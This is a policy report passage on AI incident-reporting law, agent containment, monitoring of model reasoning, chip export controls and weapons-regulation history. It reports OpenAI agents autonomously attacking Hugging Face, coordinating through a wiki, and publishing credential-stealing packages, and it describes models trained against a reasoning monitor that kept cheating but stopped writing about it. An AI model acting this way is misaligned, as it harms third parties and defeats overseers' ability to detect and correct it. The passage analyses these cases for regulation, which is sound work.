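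The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act's drafters wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose and later reused it for general-purpose models. The definition covers death and serious injury, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Read literally, it would probably exclude the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law and "property" in this context seems to mean physical objects.

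The European Commission avoids this problem by interpreting serious incidents to include serious cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice that OpenAI signed does the same, though neither interpretation binds a court. LawAI also thinks the Act applied because the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July. Once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI also had to report the internal model's role. An attack involving only internal models might not have to be reported.

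OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the Commission. It also filed a report after researchers found that 3,103 agents had used a German wiki as a noticeboard and made 14,666 edits, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). But the company filed no formal report on an incident at RubyGems, a public software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI's agents had flooded the registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. LawAI suggests that the unclear definition may be part of the reason. ECO reported that in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe.

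California's SB 53 is even harder to apply. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must report a model's deception only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer itself judges whether it does. OpenAI has also not disclosed whether its internal model exceeded the law's compute threshold.

A reporting deadline also depends on when the company notices the incident. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a 72-hour reporting period began when OpenAI had good reason to suspect its agents, it would have started more than a week after the attack began. LawAI therefore recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable ways of detecting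 incidents.

Liability looks promising for an attack of this size, because the victim can name a defendant who can pay. The obstacle is that intent matters under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer crime law, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted a break-in. LawAI thinks prosecutors have an arguable case under current law, but it wants Congress to cover companies that recklessly cause unauthorised access through their AI agents.

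Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has helped design stricter bills for New York and Rhode Island. These bills would make a developer liable, however careful it was, if its AI system does something that would be a crime or a civil wrong for a person, and no user or intermediary intended it or was negligent. The New Indian Express reports in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the EU has shelved its own plans for AI liability rules.

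Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. Preventing one requires rules on how companies contain their agents during training and tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office has asked leading developers whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. Whether the Office can legally demand such environments depends on whether the AI Act covers testing, which is disputed. The Act's research exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but that exception was probably meant for planned trials, not for models that escape a test environment.

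### Rules that assume today's methods

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident shows what can happen when lawmakers write a rule for one AI paradigm and apply it to the next. Several other rules depend on how developers currently build AI.

| Rule | What it assumes | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Capability comes mainly from large training runs | Methods that need less training or rely more on inference |
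| Tests before release | The model stays much the same afterwards | Models that keep learning while people use them |
| Human approval of each output | The system produces few enough outputs to check | Agents that take thousands of steps |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | The model works through problems in readable words | Reasoning that is unreadable or misleading |

Written reasoning is the most fragile of these. Many current models write out intermediate steps in something close to ordinary language before they act. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included this reasoning, which helped it work out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Such records would be just as useful to a court trying to establish how an attack happened.

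Companies also use a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning detected cheating much better than one that saw only its actions. They then used the monitor during training to penalise the model for reasoning that mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped writing about it. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that readable reasoning had become less reliable for monitoring. Readable reasoning could disappear altogether if developers find it more efficient for models to reason in strings of numbers, as Meta researchers got a small model to do in 2024.

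A law that relied on companies reading their models' reasoning could therefore fail without anyone breaking it. Punishing companies whose models write down harmful plans would be worse, because it would reward training that hides the plans. A safer rule would require developers to measure how often their monitoring catches planted misbehaviour, and to tell the regulator when the rate falls. Developers could then use any monitoring that works, and the regulator would learn early if a change in how models are built had made it less effective.

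### The case for rules that ignore the method

A method-neutral rule covers a specified result or event, however the developer built the system. A duty to report any cyberattack that an AI system carries out on its own would have covered the Hugging Face incident whether or not the agents were trained with reinforcement learning. Such a rule is less likely to become outdated, and companies can't avoid it by switching methods, the way seed producers avoided a European law that targeted only one way of modifying crops.

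Rules broad enough to cover different methods of building AI are less precise. A duty to keep AI systems under reasonable control would fit almost any method, but engineers could not tell from it whether agents in a test may share a software store. Until guidance or a court ruling settled the question, each company could choose the interpretation that suited it. A specific ban on sharing the store would be much clearer, but it would not stop agents that found another way to communicate.

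Neutral rules can also cover far too much. LawAI cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers are looking into tens of thousands of incidents of questionable behaviour by frontier models. If each one required a formal report, the EU's AI Office, which has about 125 staff, could easily miss the few that mattered.

LawAI's proposed amendments to SB 53 are a reasonable compromise. They would require developers to report certain observable events, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model getting around its developer's controls, even if nobody is harmed. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including unreleased ones and those below the compute threshold. A state agency could add new kinds of event without waiting for the legislature. The list would still reflect what went wrong in 2026, so LawAI would also have developers report near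 misses and anything else they consider important to public safety.

A duty to report events does little to prevent the first catastrophe. To prevent irreversible harm, lawmakers also need rules on how companies train, test and contain their systems, and those rules must refer to particular methods so that engineers can follow them. Delegated updating would suit such rules. The statute would set a general duty of containment, and an agency would set and update the technical requirements.

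## Leverage points in the chip supply chain and beyond

Rules on how companies contain their AI systems bind only the developers a regulator can reach. To influence the others, a government can act on something they all need. A leverage point is a place where a government or firm can change what many others do by acting on a few. A large cloud provider is one, because thousands of developers rent chips from it. A chokepoint is a leverage point based on an input that few suppliers make and others cannot soon replace. ASML is a chokepoint because no other company sells the machines that print the finest circuits. A cloud provider is not one if its customers could move to a rival within a month.

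### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four properties that make compute easier to govern than the other inputs to AI.

- Compute is detectable. Frontier training needs very large data centres, and only about 140 in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. A dataset or a training method can sit unnoticed on an office computer.
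- Compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Anybody can copy a published dataset or method at almost no cost.
- Compute is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run. Data has a size, but its size is a poor guide to its value, and the value of an algorithm is just as hard to put into numbers.
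- Compute has a concentrated supply chain. A few companies control several of the steps in making AI chips, whereas data comes from all over the web and new algorithms come from researchers in many countries.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
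| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are Sastry and colleagues' own judgements, and they apply to compute in industrial quantities. Nobody could track every chip that can run a small model. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a narrow model with dangerous abilities might need little compute. They still favour controlling compute because deployment is hard to police. A stolen model can run on relatively few chips, in a country whose courts won't help.

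### From lithography machines to the cloud

Concentration of supply matters most for export controls, and it varies along the chain. The fabrication and chip design shares below come from Sastry and colleagues and date from 2020 to 2023, so they show the industry's structure better than its present state.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with authority | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, all of the most advanced machines | Netherlands, and the United States through American parts | Probably a decade or more from scratch |
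| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of contract manufacturing of advanced chips; Samsung, the rest | Taiwan and South Korea, and the United States through American tools | Four or five years for an experienced company to open a factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, nearly all | South Korea and the United States | Several years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, over 90% of data-centre graphics processors | United States | Two or three years for a chip, longer for its software |
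| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, a little over 60% of the world market in 2025 | United States, and wherever the data centre stands | Weeks or months, if a rival has spare chips |

Lithography machines print circuits on silicon with light. ASML's best machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They use extreme ultraviolet light, whose very short wavelength allows finer patterns. A factory can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing each layer several times, but this costs more and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

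TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures chips that other firms design. Even TSMC took more than four years after announcing its first Arizona factory in May 2020 to produce chips there in volume, and a newcomer would also have to learn the process. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is trying to produce high-bandwidth memory too.

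Nvidia's position in chip design is easier to challenge. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, as does Huawei in China. Nvidia keeps much of its advantage because developers have spent years writing software for its processors. Cloud providers are even easier to replace, so they are a weak chokepoint, though they are useful for gathering information.

The United States doesn't make the most advanced lithography machines, and foreign companies do most of the advanced chip manufacturing. The US government claims authority over their products through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made abroad with American technology or software. The rule works best when allied governments cooperate. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML told investors China would provide about 20 per cent of its revenue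 in 2026, so the company has an interest in resisting.

### Four years of American export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. It has repeatedly tightened and loosened them.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools going to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | A new definition of restricted chips, with more tools and more countries | Tighter |
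| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and further tools | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule, with licences for chips worldwide and for some model weights | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS abandons the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends a rule on the affiliates of blacklisted companies | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 chip for China | Looser |
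| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The first version of the rules shows how much depends on the definition of a restricted chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it on 7 October 2022, as the agency's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. That version restricted chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections, and sold them legally in China for about a year. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the basis for the R1 model that made the company famous in January 2025.

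In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced connection speed with performance density, roughly how much computing a chip does for its size, in its chip export controls. The change also made it harder to get round the rule by combining many small chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that BIS extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers sending chips on to China. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then widened the controls on computing and manufacturing equipment.

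The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone much further, but it never operated. Most of its requirements were to start on 15 May 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 2025). BIS dropped it two days earlier, calling it too complex and damaging to diplomacy (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025). BIS also suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

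### The H200 and the Chinese government's refusal

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chip is about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a company's shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of its shipments of that product to American customers for use in the United States. Buyers must also stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

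The Chinese government then became the main obstacle. By May 2026, ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each but held back after official guidance, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July, although more buyers had licences. Records that a House committee released in November show approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, all marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026).

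Some chips did ship in the autumn. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports sales of $2.4 billion to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, for the H200 and related products. It also cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At the price of about $27,000 per chip that Reuters reported in December 2025, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 90,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 in Hong Kong, so either Nvidia booked most of the sales in other quarters or one of the figures is wrong. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November without explaining why.

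### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad. From October 2023, exporters could not send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule didn't clearly forbid a data centre in Malaysia from renting the chips to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips.

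BIS addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The measure is:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and roughly 750 H100s reach the threshold. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The rule therefore blocks quick frontier training but leaves plenty of capacity for small models and for inference. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated data centres. BIS would count the centres together if they shared a workload, but it would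 have to discover that they did.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions.

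BIS may lack the legal power to do all this. It previously advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to give it that power, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. BIS now claims that the 2023 rule covered such rentals all along.

By 4 December, according to Eastland, congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence act, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access. The Match Act would press allies to limit exports of chipmaking tools and let the United States impose limits itself if they refused. The Chip Security Act would require a way of detecting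 diverted chips.

### Whether the controls slow Chinese AI

The argument that export controls delay Chinese developers has five premises.

1. Developers need a great deal of advanced compute to train and run frontier models.
2. Chinese manufacturers cannot soon make enough comparable chips.
3. Officials and exporters can keep most restricted chips out of China.
4. Chinese companies cannot rent equivalent computing power abroad.
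5. Better methods, or copying from American models, do not make up for the missing compute.

There is good evidence that compute matters. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had a reason to want the ban lifted, but his complaint is consistent with the large sums American companies spend on chips.

China's own production is growing quickly. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The column, by a former congressman who opposes the new bills, gives no source for the figure. The chip count also overstates Huawei's position because its chips are slower than Nvidia's best. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5 per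 cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia that year and 4 per cent in 2026. Some of Huawei's earlier chips contained parts that TSMC had made for an intermediary without knowing where they would go. Domestic production had therefore replaced only a small part of what the controls withheld.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one data centre, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days, but this overstates their usefulness for training because smuggled chips usually end up scattered among many buyers. The Tom's Hardware article *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that newer B300 chips,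 which Nvidia cannot sell to China, turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom.

Renting probably undermined the controls more than smuggling did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The lower figure is more than four times the yearly rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the autumn. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips. Selling to them instead would still reduce what Chinese companies can rent. So the fourth premise was false for most of the period since 2023, and the results so far come from leaky controls.

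Chinese models did remain close to American ones, with the best open-weight models several months behind. A simple calculation shows what that lag might mean. If two developers use equally good methods but one has k times less compute, its delay is:

delay in years = log(k) / log(g × r)

Here g is the yearly growth in the leader's training compute and r is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, a tenfold shortage causes a delay of about 11 months. A lag of four to seven months would correspond to a shortage of only 2.4-fold to 4.6-fold. Epoch AI roughly estimated an elevenfold shortage for Kimi K2.5. By the same formula, that should have put the model about 11 months behind GPT-5, but it caught up in under six, which is some evidence against the fifth premise.

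The lag alone is not enough to tell whether the controls worked, because nobody knows how large it would have been without them. Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might have trailed by the same few months for other reasons. Other evidence would help to determine whether the controls caused a delay.

| Observation | If the controls cause delay | If they have no effect |
|---|---|---|
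| Price of restricted chips in China | Well above the price elsewhere | Close to it |
| Compute used for leading Chinese models | Falls further behind American models | Keeps pace |
| Access to Chinese models | Developers ration use or raise prices | No unusual shortages |
| Lag after the rental deadline in February 2027 | Grows over the following year | Stays the same |

The rental deadline is the most promising of these, because it may remove a large amount of computing power at a known date. Opening sales of the H200 could have tested the effect of adding computing power, but too few chips reached their buyers. The deadline will not give a clear result if Congress passes the three bills at about the same time, or if companies stockpile models' outputs and computing time beforehand. Researchers would also need better figures on training compute, which many developers keep secret.

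### How using a chokepoint encourages others to escape it

A delay can also have a drawback that appears only later. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states exploit the hubs of global networks, such as the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

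Customers usually depend on a hub because it is cheap and works well. Once a government cuts one customer off, the others have to consider that it might happen to them, and an alternative that used to look too expensive becomes worth paying for. Each new customer then helps the alternative improve.

Townhall gives the example of American satellites. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, to stop China from acquiring rocket technology. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. The comparison is weaker for lithography, because foreign companies could already build satellites, whereas nobody outside ASML has sold an extreme ultraviolet machine. China also already wanted independence, and had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the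 controls of October 2022. The controls probably made that wish more urgent and gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

The H200 episode suggests that loosening the controls doesn't easily restore dependence. American officials offered hundreds of thousands of better chips, but the Chinese government restricted imports to protect demand for domestic ones. According to The Vanguard USA, Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told TechCrunch that China had largely refused the deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. A government that wants to keep a chokepoint effective may therefore do better to restrict manufacturing tools, which are much harder to replace than chips.

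China has chokepoints of its own. Chipmakers and arms manufacturers need gallium, germanium and antimony, and China restricted exports of all three to the United States. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that China has suspended those controls only until 27 January 2027. After the US rule on remote access appeared, China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

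A chokepoint also works only while the government that controls it wants to use it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The 25 per cent tariff gives the government a financial interest in those sales. By November the Treasury and the National Security Council were directing BIS to write a stricter rule. A Chinese company that expects such reversals has good reason to buy Nvidia's chips when it can and to invest in Huawei's.

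### Location checks and usage reports

Some weaknesses of export controls arise because regulators lose track of chips after they are sold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 mechanisms that might help, on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. The most useful for monitoring range from ordinary billing records to counters that nobody has yet made secure.

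| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Each covers one provider and no privately owned chips |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable where the provider cooperates | Untested against customers who disguise their work |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split their work among providers |
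| Electricity monitoring | Deployable for rough detection | Cannot separate AI from climate models or other heavy computing |
| Tamper-resistant counters on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototypes |

Software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in tests, but that would still produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large computing jobs were AI training, and the software were 95 per cent accurate on both training and other jobs, it would correctly flag nine or ten and wrongly flag about 50. A regulator could use these flags to decide where to ask questions, but not to punish anyone.

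Location checks are further advanced than usage counters. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in mainland China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away. A cheat could still have another device answer in the chip's place, so each chip needs a secret key that nobody can extract.

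Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already does part of this. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require specialised cloud providers outside the United States to use it (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 processors, far fewer than the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement, and that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it.

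Nvidia's move weakens the main technical objection to the Chip Security Act. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, and Foster has nothing in writing.

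The Chip Security Act may still achieve little. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training but quotes the March text, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that officials could choose "periodic" inspections instead of location checks. A smuggler who knows the date of an inspection can bring the chips back for the day. The text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements, although the version in the defence bill may differ.

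Usage reporting by the chip itself remains a proposal. An H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and somebody with access to the chip's software could tamper with them. One design would spread 10,000 tiny locks across the chip to stop it from working without a valid licence. Another would put a supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, Chinese factories may have their own advanced lithography machines, and an American requirement would not apply to the chips those factories made.

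Ansari thinks designers should aim for chips that reveal tampering, because no chip can resist every attack by a state. This helps only if inspectors can visit, so it is far more useful for enforcing domestic rules than for enforcing rules between rivals who refuse inspection.

### Electricity, accounts, insurance and purchasing

Governments can also target inputs that AI companies need besides chips. None of these is a chokepoint for the whole industry, but some are easier for a government to use within its own borders.

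Heavy electricity use is hard to hide. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses around 14 megawatts, and a utility has to approve and meter the connection. Regulators could make that approval depend on security measures or on reporting what the building contains. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. But companies can avoid the grid by installing gas turbines, and a small training run uses too little power to stand out. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, averaged only about 150 kilowatts during training.

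Cloud accounts allow much finer control, since a provider can suspend one customer without affecting the others. A 2023 US executive order introduced identity checks for foreign customers of cloud companies, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Providers could add up each customer's computing use and warn the regulator when the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This would detect a developer that rents openly from one provider, but not one that owns its chips.

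Insurers could demand audits or better security before covering an AI company, as they demand sprinklers in a warehouse. Their influence depends on liability law, because a company that victims cannot successfully sue has little need for cover. Insurers can also decline the risk, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI from general liability policies. Even if insurance were compulsory, premiums would be a poor guide to the risk of very rare disasters, because insurers have no record of claims for them.

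Governments can influence AI developers through purchasing, without a new licensing system. A defence ministry can refuse to buy a model unless its developer protects the weights to a given standard, and the developer may then apply the same protection for all its customers. Governments have this influence only over companies that want their contracts. The effect also depends on what officials want, since a ministry may use its contracts to demand fewer safeguards.

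### Power and privacy

Controls at the strongest leverage points could concentrate power even if they work, because an authority that can decide who gets large amounts of compute can decide who builds advanced AI. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, list this risk along with threats to personal privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. Officials could favour companies close to the government, and large developers could support costly reporting rules that keep smaller rivals out. Other countries would depend on decisions in which they have no vote. For example, the November rule immediately disrupted chip designers in Israel that BIS had not already approved.

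Monitoring also gives power to whoever runs it. Fleet Intelligence sends data from customers' servers to Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that compete with one another. A record of when and how heavily a developer uses its chips could reveal when it is training a new model. If a government required the same monitoring of ordinary computers, it could learn about what individuals do with them.

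Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone, using privacy-preserving technology, regularly reviewing the list of controlled chips and giving companies procedural safeguards. They would also reserve compute controls for risks that justify acting before any harm occurs. These limits answer the objection about individuals fairly well if the threshold is high. The 2023 executive order required reports on clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, which no private person owns. The 750-chip threshold for Chinese customers is more than a hundred times lower and already covers universities and medium-sized companies.

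The limits do much less to prevent the concentration of power, because controls that apply only to the largest projects still let officials choose which of them go ahead. Published criteria, a right of appeal and an expiry date would restrict that discretion. American export law gives companies little protection of this kind, since it exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the procedures that other agencies must follow and from most court review. Requiring companies to report large clusters would be a safer use of the same leverage point than letting officials decide who may have one, though it would do less to stop a dangerous project.

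## Regulation tolerance and what states will accept

Regulation tolerance, an idea from the law of war, is how readily states accept legal limits on a technology, given its features. It matters when a rule needs other states' consent. The United States can restrict chip exports without China's agreement, but a limit on what both countries do with AI needs the consent of both. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, examined centuries of attempts to limit weapons and asked why some succeeded quickly while others, aimed at apparently similar weapons, failed. Legal principles such as the ban on unnecessary suffering explain only part of the difference, because states accept the principles without agreeing on what they forbid. Watts thinks the weapons' features explain much of the rest.

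### Six criteria from the history of weapons

| Criterion | What it asks | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Can the weapon reach targets that others cannot, or win a war? | Effective weapons resist limits | Nuclear weapons |
| Novelty | Does it differ in kind from older weapons? | Mixed | States accepted early limits on chemical weapons but resisted them on submarines |
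| Deployment | How many armed forces already rely on it? | Common weapons resist bans, but less often limits on use | Landmines |
| Medical compatibility | Can military hospitals treat the wounds? | Weapons that cause treatable wounds resist limits | Ordinary bullets |
| Disruptiveness | Does it threaten those whose power rests on older weapons? | Disruptive weapons resist limits | The crossbow |
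| Notoriety | How strongly does the public disapprove of it? | Notorious weapons tolerate limits | Cluster munitions |

Watts thinks a weapon's effectiveness may matter most. Incendiary weapons cause terrible burns, and campaigners have tried hard to outlaw them, but these weapons can drive fire into fortifications that few others can reach. States agreed only to restrict their use near concentrations of civilians. Poison gas can also enter fortifications, but it works slowly and may drift back onto the troops who released it. It did not win the First World War for either side, and states soon agreed to a qualified ban on its use.

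States can ban a weapon after it has been deployed, but the ban takes longer. Campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions began around 1970 and took decades to produce treaties banning them. The United States, Russia and China, which had invested most heavily in both weapons, still resisted the bans.

The criteria can also conflict. Poison was an excellent tool for assassinating rulers, so its disruptiveness should have made it resist regulation. But people find poison revolting, doctors often cannot treat poisoning, and poison was never much use in open battle. Watts therefore weighs the criteria against one another, and he allows that politics, religion, timing or the negotiators' personalities may outweigh them all. He adds that states that refuse to ban a weapon may still accept limits on its use.

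### Blinding lasers, crossbows and submarines

In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used one in combat. Watts cites reports that the US Army was developing at least ten laser weapons, but armies seem to have wanted lasers mainly for disabling optical sensors, which the ban still allows, so they gave up little. Blinding lasers also have poor medical compatibility, since no field hospital can repair a burned retina. Even with these factors in its favor, the ban took a long effort because states at first resisted any rule on the subject.

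The Catholic Church banned the crossbow at the Second Lateran Council in 1139. The council appealed to religion and humanity, but Watts thinks it mainly wanted to protect mounted nobles from a weapon that threatened their place on the battlefield. Armies kept using crossbows anyway. Any commander who obeyed the ban would have given up an effective weapon that his enemies could keep.

Submarines threatened Britain's surface fleet, and several attempts to ban them in the twentieth century failed. States also tried to limit their use, and rules agreed in 1936 required a submarine to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Surfacing to do this cost the submarine its concealment and exposed it to fire, and it had no room for the crew. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) explains that states held back at first but abandoned such limits once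 war had shown how hard they were to follow.

### Two other accounts of why limits succeed

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof asks a narrower question than Watts, namely what makes a complete ban succeed. In Scharre and Lamberth's summary, she identifies eight factors that help:

- the weapon causes needless suffering;
- it cannot discriminate between soldiers and civilians;
- it has not proved its military value;
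- other weapons can do the same job;
- the ban is narrow and clear about what it allows;
- an existing treaty already restricts the weapon;
- campaigners and the public support the ban;
- enough countries join, including the ones that matter most.

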